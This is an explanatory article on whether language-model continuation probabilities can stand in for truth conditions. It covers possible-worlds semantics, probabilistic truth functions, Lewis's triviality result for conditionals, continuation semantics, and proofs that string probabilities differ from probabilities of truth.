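# Continuation probabilities of language models as a proxy for truth conditions

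## What a continuation probability is and what truth conditions are

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. The truth conditions of a sentence are the conditions under which it is true. Formal semantics, which studies meaning using logic, uses them to state what sentences mean. Engineers built language models to predict text, and semanticists adopted truth conditions from logicians such as Alfred Tarski. Now that language models answer questions and write essays, researchers ask whether their probabilities can serve as a proxy for truth conditions, or at least help estimate how likely a sentence is to be true. Both notions have exact definitions, and much of the disagreement depends on those definitions.

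### From a text to a number

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Its example is the string "So long and thanks for", where a string is a sequence of characters or words considered apart from its meaning. The model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Real models spread the probability over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers breaks into 27 tokens.

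To get the probability of a longer continuation, one multiplies. Once the model has "So long and thanks for all" as its context, it gives 0.77 to "the". The continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and "all your", with 0.17 at the second step, gets about 0.07. The general rule is the chain rule of probability. For a context x and a continuation y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ,

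p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

This product is the continuation probability.

The probability of a whole sentence is calculated the same way, with markers added for its beginning and end. Jurafsky and Martin give an example using a very simple model that predicts each word from only the word before it, with probabilities estimated from 9,332 sentences typed or spoken to a restaurant guide for Berkeley, California. "I want English food" has probability 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or 0.000031. "I want Chinese food" has probability of about 0.00019, six times as much. The gap reflects what people in Berkeley tended to ask for, and has no bearing on whether a given customer who says either sentence is telling the truth. With the end marker, the probabilities of all sentences of all lengths add up to one, so one sentence can become more probable only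 if others become less probable, even though many sentences can be true at once. Because the products shrink so fast, practitioners store and report their logarithms, the "log probabilities" in many paper titles.

The single-token probabilities come from a neural network that computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum, which turns the scores into probabilities. In the "So long" example, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become the four probabilities above. Users can divide the scores by a setting called temperature before this step. Jurafsky and Martin show that a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 10 lowers it to 0.27. Because the probability can change while the text and the world stay the same, anyone who wants to use it as evidence about truth has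 to fix a temperature first, normally 1.

Training determines what a continuation probability estimates. In pretraining, developers adjust the network to give more probability to the token that actually comes next in a huge collection of text, so its probabilities approximate how people's writing continues. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the next stage, post-training, as further training on example conversations and on responses that people have ranked for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. After post-training, the probabilities no longer estimate frequencies in any existing body of text, so a result about a model that has only been pretrained may not hold for the chatbot made from it, and vice versa.

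A continuation probability also belongs to a particular wording, which complicates its use as a proxy for truth conditions. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a model that assesses a patient and assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation", two phrases for the same clinical state. Rewording the prompt without changing the information might change the split to 0.20 and 0.40. The favoured phrase has changed, but the urgent meaning still has a total of 0.60. Computing that total requires someone to decide that the two phrases mean the same thing, because the token probabilities don't show this. The total is also still a probability of words. Dixon treats the probability that the patient's case is urgent as a separate quantity, to be linked to the words by calibration against known cases.

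### Truth conditions as sets of worlds

The classic account of when two phrases mean the same starts from truth. Esipova, Theiler and Champollion (2020), in *Introduction to Semantics*, ask students about the sentence that it was raining in Saint Petersburg at six in the morning on 23 August 1989. Hardly anyone knows whether it is true (its truth value), but every English speaker knows what the weather would have to have been for it to be true. They know its truth conditions, and on this approach that knowledge is a large part of understanding the sentence.

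Possible worlds make the idea of truth conditions precise. A possible world is a complete way things could be, detailed enough to settle whether any given sentence is true. The proposition a sentence expresses is the set of worlds in which the sentence is true. Nolan (2012), in *Possible Worlds Semantics*, reports that some philosophers take these worlds to be real alternate universes and more take them to be abstract objects, but that the choice between these views makes no difference for many formal purposes.

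Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, give an example with four worlds, w₀ to w₃, in which John has zero, one, two and three cats respectively. The sentence "John has at least two cats" is true only in w₂ and w₃, so its proposition is the set {w₂, w₃}. They write the proposition of a sentence x as ⟦x⟧.

Sets of worlds can also carry probabilities. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the four worlds have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The probability of truth of a sentence is the sum over the worlds in its proposition:

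| Sentence | Proposition | Probability of truth |
|---|---|---|
| John has no cats | {w₀} | 0.50 |
| John has at least one cat | {w₁, w₂, w₃} | 0.50 |
| John has at least two cats | {w₂, w₃} | 0.20 |
| John has at most two cats | {w₀, w₁, w₂} | 0.95 |
| John has at least two cats and at most two cats | {w₂} | 0.15 |

The last row shows how the approach builds the meaning of a long sentence from its parts. "And" selects the worlds where both propositions are true, here only w₂. "Not" selects the worlds where a proposition is false, which is why the first two rows add up to one.

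A sentence x entails a sentence y when y is true in every world where x is true, that is, when ⟦x⟧ is a subset of ⟦y⟧. "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat" because {w₂, w₃} is a subset of {w₁, w₂, w₃}. A sentence therefore cannot have a higher probability of truth than a sentence it entails.

Merrill and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of probability in their notation. They write p(z) for the probability of a text z, meaning how often one should expect to find it in a body of writing, and p(⟦z⟧) for the probability that z is true. On the usual analysis, "John has a cat" and "John has at least one cat" are true in the same worlds, so they have the same p(⟦z⟧), but the first has a higher p(z) because people write it far more often.

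The worlds approach has a well-known problem with sentences that are true in every possible world. "2 + 2 = 4" and "There are infinitely many prime numbers" are two such sentences, so both express the same proposition, the set of all worlds. Yet most people would say that they mean different things, and somebody could believe one without believing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) calls this kind of case the central problem for the approach. It matters here because a language model assigns different continuation probabilities after the two sentences, since different texts follow them. Truth conditions are the standard for judging the proxy, but they miss some differences in meaning.

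### Why anyone would want a proxy, and four versions of it

Truth conditions are hard to write down for large numbers of sentences, because a semanticist needs a rule for each word and each way of combining words. Nolan gives rules for names, quantifiers such as "something", and connectives such as "and", but concedes that they barely touch the complexity of a natural language and do not even cover tense. Truth conditions also don't determine which world is the actual one. By contrast, running a language model gives a probability for any string. Probabilities are also well suited to learning. *Semantic Composition via Probabilistic Model Theory* (2017) develops a formal semantics that replaces true and false with probabilistic truth functions, partly because a learner can adjust a probability little by little.

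The hope that text alone might be enough comes from distributional semantics, the view that the contexts in which an expression occurs reveal or make up its meaning. The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954 that differences in meaning go with differences in distribution. Bond (2026) pairs this proposal with J. R. Firth's line from 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

"Continuation probabilities as a proxy for truth conditions" can mean at least four things.

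(a) *The probability of a sentence is its probability of truth*, or at least the two rise and fall together. Researchers already rely on a similar assumption. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) treats the probability of a sentence as a measure of how plausible the described event is. An experiment in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) uses 395 pairs of sentences that differ only in the last word, such as an archer who releases an arrow or an interview, and counts a model as right when it gives the sensible ending more probability. But a plausible sentence can still be false. Archers do release arrows, but a particular archer may not have released one, and the experiment does not test whether the sentences are true.

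(b) *The relation between the probabilities of sentence pairs is a sign of entailment.* This approach compares the probabilities of texts, none of which has to be a probability of truth. For example, it compares the probability that "John has at least two cats" is directly followed by "John has at least one cat" with the probability of some other sequence built from the same two sentences. Merrill and colleagues call such a comparison a distributional relation, and ask whether one holds exactly when the first sentence entails the second. If one does, a model with perfect probabilities would contain the entailments of the language even if nobody had ever written down a description of a world.

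(c) *The whole distribution of continuations is the meaning of a sentence.* This is the most ambitious version. *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (2022) calls it continuation semantics, and argues that over a suitable set of strings it can reproduce logical consequence and draw finer distinctions than truth conditions do. *Limits for Learning with Language Models* (2023) assigns each sentence the set of strings that describe situations in which the sentence is true, and one sentence then entails another when the first sentence's set lies inside the second's. This is inclusion again, with descriptions in place of worlds. The difficulty is that a logician selects strings because they describe situations that make the sentence true, while a trained model weights strings by how text tends to continue, and nothing guarantees that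 the two selections agree. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) imposes the agreement as a constraint that if a text has denied that an object has some property, no admissible continuation may ascribe that property to it. Adding such a constraint as a repair suggests that its designers did not expect ordinary training to produce the agreement.

(d) *The probability of "yes" or "true" as an answer is the model's credence*, its degree of belief in a proposition. One puts the sentence into a question and reads off the probabilities of the possible answers. Jurafsky and Martin describe the same technique for judging the tone of a sentence, by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" after a suitable prompt. The technique works because answers often follow questions in the text that models learn from. Asking the model to print a figure, such as "70%",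 is a different measurement, and Dixon warns that the printed figure may reflect rounding or habits of following instructions.

Evidence against one version may not count against the others. Sentence probabilities could be poor estimates of whether sentences are true and still reveal entailment when compared in pairs. A model's raw sentence probabilities could also mostly reflect length and word choice, even if its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether a claim is true is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often such claims are true.

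### Three questions that are easy to run together

Whether a continuation probability tracks truth, whether the sentence the model produces has meaning, and whether the model understands that sentence are separate questions, and their answers can differ. People often infer an answer to one from an answer to another, usually in the direction of their prior opinion of language models. A barometer reading tracks the weather, but nobody thinks the barometer understands it. A tourist reading aloud from a phrasebook may produce a meaningful Hungarian sentence without understanding it. Many people who understand English well are poor judges of what is true.

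In 1970 the philosopher David Lewis distinguished the description of a language, which pairs symbols with aspects of the world, from the facts about people that make it the language they use, and wrote that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theories of the first kind semantic and theories of the second kind metasemantic. Sets of worlds belong to semantics. They specify what "John has at least two cats" means in English, but not whether a machine that prints those words is using English, or what would make that the case. Those questions are metasemantic, and measuring probabilities can't answer them without a theory of what gives words their meaning.

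Understanding raises further questions about what happens inside the model and whether any of it amounts to belief or intention. Millière and Buckner therefore discuss the meaning of outputs, internal representation and attitudes such as belief separately. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, narrows the question to how models represent the meanings of words and sentences, as a step towards the broader question of understanding. Others try to settle the question by arguing that a system trained to predict the next token can do nothing else, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. This argument ignores post-training and equates the training objective with a full account of what the system does. The chain rule describes how to compute a probability from a model's outputs, but not how the network produces those outputs or whether anything in that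 process deserves to be called understanding.

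## Semantic theories that replace true and false with probabilities

In the example of John's cats, each world had a probability, but "John has at least two cats" was either true or false in any one world. Some semanticists go further and assign a probability to whether a word applies to a thing. Their theories are a useful comparison for language models because these semanticists had to work out when a number between 0 and 1 counts as a probability of truth, and because some of the theories get their numbers from text.

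### Truth on a scale from 0 to 1

Classical semantics starts with a set of individuals. A predicate such as "cat" or "red" is a function that maps each individual to 1 if the predicate is true of it and to 0 if not. *Semantic Composition via Probabilistic Model Theory* gives an example with three cats, a carrot and a bowl of rice. "Cat" maps the three cats to 1 and the food to 0. The paper uses situations instead of whole worlds. A situation is a small group of individuals and the relations between them, such as a picture, a story and an event of telling. A classical theory contains a set of these situations.

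Guy Emerson and Ann Copestake, who developed functional distributional semantics at Cambridge, generalise this picture by replacing the set of situations with a probability distribution over situations. They also let a predicate map an individual to any value from 0 to 1, which makes the predicate a probabilistic truth function. The predicate "cup" can then assign an intermediate value to a vessel halfway between a typical cup and a typical bowl.

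For a sentence that applies one predicate to one individual, the two changes combine into a single number:

P(the sentence is true) = Σₓ P(x) × t(x).

Here x ranges over the individuals that the sentence might be about, P(x) is the probability of x, and t(x) is the value of the predicate for x. If t only takes the values 0 and 1, the sum is the total probability of the cases in which the sentence is true, as in the table of John's cats. If we also ignore how likely each situation is and consider only which ones are possible, we get back the classical theory, with a set of situations and functions to {0,1}.

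A trained model approaches this special case but doesn't reach it, because the neural networks that compute the truth functions end in a step that only yields values strictly between 0 and 1. *Semantic Composition via Probabilistic Model Theory* defends this by arguing that a learner that assigns something probability zero can never revise that, whatever the evidence. Still, a useful truth function must closely resemble a classical one. Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no features describe an individual and exactly 40 of them hold at once. That allows about 10⁷² kinds of individual. If a topic such as rock-climbing uses only 200 of the features, it covers one in 10³⁰ of those kinds. For a listener to infer from a word that the topic is rock-climbing, the word's probability of truth has to be about 10³⁰ times higher for the kinds the topic covers than for the rest.

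The framework learns from text, so it needs an account of how text depends on truth. In *Functional Distributional Semantics*, Emerson and Copestake (2016) assume that a situation comes about, that each predicate is then true or false of each individual in it, and that a speaker picks one of the true predicates at random, weighted by word frequency. They admit that real speakers choose words in more complicated ways, but their account still separates truth from word choice. Suppose that "dog" and "animal" are both certainly true of some creature, that no other word applies to it, and that "dog" is five times as frequent. The speaker then says "dog" with probability 5/6 and "animal" with probability 1/6, even though each word is true with probability 1. A language model outputs only probabilities of word choice, like 5/6 and 1/6. Recovering the probabilities of truth from them requires an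 assumption about how speakers choose among true words.

It is unclear how far this approach can go. In *Truth conditions at scale, and beyond*, Emerson presents truth-conditional models trained on large textual, visual and ontological datasets, and reports benefits over models without truth conditions. Emerson also argues in this talk that reducing all language understanding to truth conditions is computationally intractable. In *Vérité, utilité, intractabilité*, Emerson (2025) looks back on ten years of asking whether truth conditions can be learned from data and answers, "Yes, but it's hard."

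### Uncertain facts and vague words

A probability of 0.5 for "the ball is red" can come from uncertainty about the ball or from the vagueness of "red". The ball may be in a closed bag and equally likely to be bright red or bright blue, in which case opening the bag settles the question. Or it may be in plain view with a colour between red and orange, so that half of all speakers would call it red, and looking more closely would not settle the question. In the formula above, P(x) represents the uncertainty about the ball and t(x) represents the vagueness of "red", but the sum is 0.5 in both cases and does not distinguish them.

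Emerson and Copestake use the example of bell peppers to distinguish two probabilities. They write P(t | x) for the probability that a word applies to a given thing, and P(x | t) for the probability that a thing is of a given kind, given only that the word applies to it. By Bayes' rule, P(x | t) is proportional to P(t | x) × P(x). The numbers below are invented but follow their example, for a vegetable with the shape of a pepper and an unknown colour.

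| Colour | P(x), before hearing the word | P(t \| x), "bell pepper" applies | P(x \| t), after hearing the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Green | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Purple | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Blue | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The middle column represents knowledge of English. Its values don't have to add up to one, because a word can apply fully to many kinds of thing. The values in the last column must add up to one, and they depend on beliefs about vegetables. Most speakers would be fairly willing to call a blue one a pepper if they saw it, even if they are sure none exists. Someone who only sees how often people write "blue pepper" can't easily tell whether the phrase is rare because the word "pepper" fits blue ones badly or because they don't exist.

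Emerson and Copestake interpret the value of a truth function as how likely a speaker is to judge that the word applies. *A Compositional Bayesian Semantics* (Bernardy, Blanck and colleagues, 2018) similarly defines the probability of a whole sentence as the likelihood that an idealised speaker would accept the assertion. The speaker has to be idealised because actual speakers accept plenty of falsehoods, and a widely believed myth would otherwise count as probably true.

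Other probabilistic theories differ mostly in where the probabilities come from. Noah Goodman and Daniel Lassiter hand-build small probabilistic programs to represent meanings and show how word meaning and knowledge of the world interact. Robin Cooper and colleagues assign probabilities to judgements that a situation is of a certain type. They discuss learning, but Emerson (2020) notes in *Linguists Who Use Probabilistic Models Love Them* that they assume a richer input than text alone.

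### Probabilities do not combine like truth values

In classical logic "and" is truth-functional: whoever knows whether A is true and whether B is true knows whether "A and B" is true. With probabilities this fails. The probability of a conjunction follows the rule

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B on the supposition that A. If A and B each have a probability of 0.5, P(B | A) can still be anything from 0 to 1, so P(A and B) can be anything from 0 to 0.5. A fair die is enough to see this. Let A be "the die lands even". Each sentence B in the table has a probability of exactly 0.5.

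| B | Outcomes that make both true | P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|
| The die lands odd | none | 0 |
| The die lands on 3 or less | 2 | 1/6 |
| A second fair die lands even | half of the even throws | 1/4 |
| The die lands on 4 or more | 4, 6 | 1/3 |
| The die does not land odd | 2, 4, 6 | 1/2 |

A probabilistic semantics therefore can't build the meaning of "A and B" from the probabilities of A and B alone, because a sentence's probability leaves out which worlds the sentence is true in. It has to find the worlds in which both sentences are true and add up their probabilities. Negation is an exception, since P(not A) is always 1 − P(A). The next section uses this as a simple test, which string probabilities fail.

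Fuzzy logic also gives sentences values between 0 and 1, but it treats them as degrees of truth and keeps the connectives truth-functional. In the best-known version, "A and B" gets the smaller of the two values, so every row of the table would get 0.5, including the first, in which the die lands both even and odd. Some versions multiply the values instead, which gives every row 0.25. These values are wrong for a die. They are a little easier to defend for vagueness, because people do sometimes say of a borderline ball that it is red and it isn't. But either rule gives that sentence the same value as "it is red and it is round" when "round" also gets 0.5. Most of the theories in this section use probabilities for this reason, which means they have to keep track of how sentences depend on one another.

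### When everything is red

Vague words are hard to combine with precise ones such as "every". On the classical account, "every A is B" is true if the share of As that are B is 1, while "some" requires a share above 0 and "most" a share above 1/2. Emerson and Copestake had therefore translated these into conditions on a conditional probability, respectively P(B | A) = 1, P(B | A) > 0 and P(B | A) > 1/2.

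Emerson found that this fails even in a world with only one object. If "red" is true of that object with probability *p*, then "everything is red" is true only if *p* is exactly 1, and "something is red" is false only if *p* is exactly 0. Since a trained truth function never gives exactly 0 or 1, "everything is red" is false and "something is red" is true whatever the object looks like.

Emerson solves this by no longer combining a precise quantifier with a vague predicate. He treats "red" as a probability distribution over precise predicates, each of which draws a sharp line between red and not red. Suppose there is only one object, and it counts as red with probability *p*. Then "everything is red" and "something is red" are both true when it counts as red and both false otherwise, so each has probability *p*, which is the sensible answer. For longer sentences, one picks a precise version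 of every predicate, evaluates the quantifier classically, and averages over the choices. Emerson credits the idea to Lassiter and connects it to supervaluationism, an older theory on which a vague sentence is true if it is true under every way of making its vague words precise.

With two objects, the dependence between sentences matters again. Suppose "red" has a value of 0.9 for one object and 0.6 for the other. If the only uncertainty is where red begins on a single scale of redness, the first object is red whenever the paler one is. "Everything is red" then gets 0.6 and "something is red" gets 0.9. If the two judgements were independent, the values would be 0.54 and 0.96. The values for the individual objects therefore do not determine the values of these sentences, just as 0.5 and 0.5 did not determine the value of the conjunction.

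The repair takes a lot of computation because it averages over a great many precise predicates. Generic sentences such as "dogs bark" avoid this. Emerson sets the probability that "As are B" is true equal to the share of As that are B, and using the vague values directly then gives roughly the same result as averaging. He points out that this agrees with evidence that children learn generics more easily than "every" and "most". "Mosquitoes carry malaria" still gets a low probability of truth, since many mosquitoes don't. Following Michael Henry Tessler and Goodman, he explains that people say it anyway because hardly any other animals carry malaria, so even a small share is worth knowing about. A sentence can thus be worth saying even though its literal meaning is given a low probability of truth, which is a problem for inferring truth from what people write.

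### No sentence has the conditional probability as its probability of truth

The rule for "and" has the same form as the chain rule that multiplies token probabilities, and p(y | x), the basic output of a language model, looks like P(B | A). One might therefore read p(y | x) as the probability that some sentence is true, most obviously "if x, then y".

Philosophers had the same hope about ordinary conditional probabilities. Ernest Adams argued in the 1960s that people are willing to assert "if A, then C" to the extent that they find C probable given A. The neatest explanation would be that the conditional expresses a proposition, written A → C, and that its probability of truth always equals P(C | A). Robert Stalnaker proposed this in 1970, and Schwarz found the same suggestion in a textbook on confirmation theory that David Lewis drafted in 1969 and abandoned. It was also Lewis who refuted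 it, in a paper of 1976. Lewis, in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, reprints the proof, which takes only a few lines:

1. Suppose that P(A → C) = P(C | A) for every probability function P.
2. Somebody who learns that C is true moves to a new probability function, and the supposition must hold for that one too. C is now certain, so P(A → C | C) = P(C | A and C) = 1.
3. In the same way, for somebody who learns that C is false, P(A → C | not C) = P(C | A and not C) = 0.
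4. The probability of any proposition is the average of its probabilities given C and given not C, weighted by how likely those are. So P(A → C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not C) = P(C).
5. Lines 1 and 4 together give P(C | A) = P(C).

In other words, no sentence would ever be evidence for or against another. But for a fair die, let A be "it lands even" and C be "it lands on six". P(C | A) is 1/3 and P(C) is 1/6, so the supposition is false. The proof requires only that "A and C" and "A and not C" both have probabilities above zero. The supposition can still hold in languages that don't have three possible sentences of which no two can be true together. Lewis calls such languages trivial, and people have called his theorem the triviality result ever since.

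Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, shows that limiting the equation to probability functions that could represent somebody's beliefs does little to avoid the contradiction. It still arises if people update only on the limited range of things that could be their total evidence, or if evidence shifts their probabilities without making them certain.

His proof assumes that A → C stands for the same proposition before and after somebody learns something, so it does not apply if the meaning of A → C may change with the probability function. Pruss proves in *Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities without Triviality* that one can extend any probability space to a larger one with a conditional that satisfies the equation. The die shows why a larger space is needed. The probability that it lands on one, given that it doesn't land on six, is 1/5,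 but the probability of any set of the six outcomes is a multiple of 1/6, so one has to divide the worlds more finely. Emerson's generics avoid the proof in the same way. Their probability of truth is a conditional probability, but whether they are true depends on the whole distribution over situations, so "As are B" stands for a different proposition whenever that distribution changes.

On Stalnaker's account, "if A, then C" expresses a fixed proposition, which is true in a world if C is true in the most similar world where A is true. Lewis works out the probability of such a sentence. In an example with three worlds, each has a probability of 1/3, and A is true only in the first two. Conditioning on A removes the third world and leaves the others with 1/2 each. The calculation for Stalnaker's conditional instead moves the third world's probability to whichever of the other two is most similar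 to it. If that is the second, the first world ends up with 1/3 and the second with 2/3. The sentence therefore has a probability of being true, but this generally differs from the conditional probability of C given A.

### What defenders of conditional probability reply

Adams kept the link between conditionals and conditional probability but gave up truth conditions for conditionals. On his view, a conditional is not the kind of sentence that is true or false, and its "probability" is not the probability that it is true. Lewis accepts that his proof does not count against this position.

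*Do Conditionals Have Truth Conditions?* (Edgington, 1986) defends Adams with an argument that needs no algebra. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives a compact version based on two ordinary judgements. Suppose you know only that at least one of two balls, x and y, is red. You can then be certain that if x isn't red, y is. Now suppose you are 90% sure that Sue won't get a job offer, and think it only 10% likely that she will decline if she gets one. You can reasonably reject "if they offer Sue the job, she will decline".

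No proposition fits both judgements. If a proposition is true whenever "not A, or B" is true, it is at least as probable as "not A". In Sue's case, that makes it at least 90% probable, even though you rejected the sentence. If a proposition can be false even when "not A, or B" is true, then knowing that one of the balls is red isn't enough to make you certain of the conditional about the balls. Every proposition is of one kind or the other. The conditional probability fits both judgements, at 1 for the balls and 0.1 for Sue, so it can't be the probability that a proposition is true.

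Lewis preferred to keep truth conditions. He took "if A, then B" to be true whenever A is false or B is true, as in logic textbooks, and explained by other means why people assert conditionals according to the conditional probability. On this reading, "if the die lands even, it lands on six" has a probability of 2/3, since 1, 3, 5 and 6 all make it true, whereas Edgington and most people who have not studied logic would say 1/3. Lewis worried that, on Adams's view, semanticists could no longer use what they know about calculating the truth conditions of a long sentence from those of its parts, because some parts would have none. Edgington answers that the textbook reading also gives implausible results for long sentences. It makes "either B if A, or B if not A" true in every case, so anyone who rejects "if the Conservatives lose, Thatcher will resign" would have to accept that she will resign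 if they win.

*Indicative conditionals* (Cantwell, 2006) takes a middle position, on which a conditional is true if both parts are true, false if the "if" part is true and the other part is false, and without a truth value if the "if" part is false. The probability that it is true, given that it has a truth value, is then P(A and B) / P(A), which is the conditional probability. This seems the simplest of the replies, but the resulting score is not a probability of truth in the sense of the cats table, because a sentence without a truth value in some worlds doesn't divide the worlds into those where it is true and those where it is false.

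Adams also showed that probabilities can express logical validity. An argument without conditionals is valid if and only if, under every probability function, the improbability of the conclusion is no greater than the sum of the premises' improbabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two premises that are each 99% probable guarantee a conclusion at least 98% probable, but a hundred such premises may guarantee nothing. A high conditional probability of B given A under a single function, such as one trained language model, doesn't show that the argument from A to B is valid, because it may only reflect how things usually are.

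Conditional probabilities can still be evidence about truth. If A is true and one knows nothing else relevant, P(B | A) is how confident one should be in B. Lewis's result rules out reading P(B | A) as the probability of a separate sentence that is true or false regardless of what anyone believes. Even an ideal language model, whose p(y | x) matched the probability that y is true given x, would therefore give the probability of y *on the supposition of x*. If the prompt is false, that probability can be correct without indicating whether y is true.

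A quantity can also obey the laws of probability without involving truth. Lewis notes that one can restate the laws with "deducible" in place of "true in every world where", and Karl Popper had already given axioms for conditional probability that presuppose no notion of truth. In 1977 Hartry Field used probabilities of that sort to describe the role a sentence plays in a person's thinking, which he distinguished from what its words refer to. Unlike the probabilities of strings, all of these probabilities have to respect logic, for instance by giving equivalent sentences the same value.

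### Meaning as a set of continuations

A more radical proposal is to derive logic from text. Clarke (2007), in *Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language an Algebraic Framework*, represents the meaning of a string as a list of numbers, with one entry for each context the string could occur in. The lists have a natural partial order, in which one string comes below another if its entry is no larger in any context, and Clarke interprets this order as entailment. "Cat" would entail "animal" if "animal" occurred at least as often as "cat" in every context. In ordinary text it doesn't, because people writing about their cats usually write "cat" rather than "animal". Clarke applies the idea to an idealised model of a corpus and offers it as a set of constraints on theories of meaning, not as a method for finding entailments in a collection of documents.

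*Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, by Nicholas Asher and others, cites earlier work that used strings to define the meanings of tense and of words like "every" and "some". The paper's claim that continuations can reproduce logical consequence depends on choosing the appropriate set of strings and on "certain mild assumptions", for which it cites a 1974 paper by John Reynolds, a computer scientist who studied continuations in programming languages, where a continuation is the rest of a program.

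Let the continuations of a sentence be all the texts that can follow it without contradiction. Then x entails y exactly when every continuation of x is also a continuation of y. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", and every text that can consistently follow the first can also follow the second. The reverse fails because "He does not have two" can follow "John has at least one cat" but contradicts "John has at least two cats". This test requires the language to have a denial for every sentence, because when x does not entail y, the denial of y can follow x but not y. It also requires writers never to take anything back, but they sometimes do in ordinary English, as in "John has two cats. Sorry, one."

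The most important assumption is that somebody has already sorted the consistent texts from the inconsistent ones. Since x entails y exactly when x together with the denial of y is inconsistent, a complete list of the consistent texts already determines every entailment. The construction proves that continuations can represent truth-conditional meaning, but not that a language model's continuations represent it correctly. Asher and his co-authors say that, for this, the model has to learn "the right probability distribution over the right set of strings".

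It is also hard to get such a set from a language model, for a reason that resembles Emerson's problem with "everything is red". The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so every string is a possible continuation of every other. If all strings with non-zero probability count, all sentences have the same continuations and each entails all the rest. Avoiding this requires a cutoff below which a continuation doesn't count, but a low probability can mean that a text is contradictory, or only that it is long, badly spelled or about something unusual.

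The same paper illustrates the finer distinctions in continuations by comparing "If we do this, 2/3 of the population will be saved" with "If we do this, 1/3 of the population will die". The two have the same truth conditions, but a text is more likely to discuss how to carry out the plan after the first, and how to find alternatives after the second. The same texts can *consistently* follow both sentences, but with different probabilities. A theory of everything that sentences convey should probably include such differences. They are noise in a proxy for truth conditions, however, and a model's probabilities don't separate them from differences in truth conditions.

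## Proofs that string probabilities are not probabilities of truth

Suppose a text begins "John has two cats." Each of these sentences must then be true:

- John has a cat.
- John has at least one cat.
- John does not have zero cats.
- Somebody has two cats.
- Either John has two cats or it is raining.

Given the first sentence, each of the five has a probability of truth of 1, so these probabilities add up to 5. Their continuation probabilities can add up to at most 1, because only one sentence can come next, so they average at most 0.2. In practice the average is far lower, because "He adores them" and everything else people write after mentioning somebody's cats also have some probability of coming next. One can also extend the list forever ("Either John has two cats or it is snowing"), so almost all of these truths must have a continuation probability close to zero.

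Only complete sentences compete in this way. "John has two cats" is also the beginning of "John has two cats and a dog", so the two exclude each other only once a full stop or an end marker closes them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the same competition between different wordings of one answer, such as "computer" and "PC". Truths with different meanings also compete, as the list about John shows.

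### Strong hallucination

Nicholas Asher and Swarnadeep Bhar build a proof on this competition in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*. They compare a model's probabilities with what they call objective distributions. Each possible world has one, which assigns probabilities to propositions and obeys the laws of probability. An ordinary hallucination is, roughly, a large divergence from the distribution for the actual world. A *strong hallucination* is a large divergence from every one of these distributions, so the model is wrong regardless of the facts.

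In one example, Llama 2, a model from 2023, was asked whether "A young girl rides her bike" entails "This little girl is riding her bike", and was told to answer "entailment" if the second sentence can't be false when the first is true. The model wrote that the second sentence could not be false, and then answered "neutral".

According to their Proposition 1, every model that picks its output from a distribution over strings must strongly hallucinate. Write μ for the model's distribution and P for an objective one. The proof makes three points:

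1. Take a sentence φ and its negation. If any other string has a positive probability, μ(φ) + μ(not φ) is less than 1, because all strings share a total of 1. But P(φ) + P(not φ) is always exactly 1.
2. For every sentence Q, "not both Q and not Q" is a logical truth, so P gives it a probability of 1. There are as many of these truths as there are sentences, and μ can give a probability of 1 to only one string.
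3. If φ entails ℓ, then P(ℓ | φ) = 1. If μ(ℓ | φ) were also 1, nothing else could follow φ, including the other sentences that φ entails. So μ can't always give logically equivalent sentences the same value, as P does.

The last point also has a quicker proof. "John has a cat" is equivalent to "John has a cat and John has a cat", to the version with three copies, and so on without end. If all these strings had the same positive probability, their probabilities would add up to more than 1.

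This arithmetic is correct, and it refutes the idea that a sentence's probability is its probability of truth. But it doesn't show that a model will write anything illogical. For example, a model could continue "John has two cats, so" with "John has a cat" half of the time and "John has at least one cat" the other half. It would never write anything false. But it would give each sentence a probability of 0.5, where every objective distribution gives 1, so by the definition it would strongly hallucinate.

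The definition has this odd result because Asher and Bhar treat the probability of a string as a degree of belief in what the string says. For people, the two are clearly different. Almost everyone is certain that the Earth is round but unlikely to say so in their next sentence.

Treating string probabilities as degrees of belief can also lead to bets that are certain to lose. Suppose a language has only four sentences: p, "not p", q, and "p or not p". A model gives p and q a probability of 1/4 each and "not p" a probability of 0, which leaves at most 1/2 for "p or not p". A gambler who believed "p or not p" to degree 1/2 would risk 10 euros to win 1,000 by betting against it. The gambler would expect to gain 495 euros but would certainly lose 10, because the sentence is always true. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

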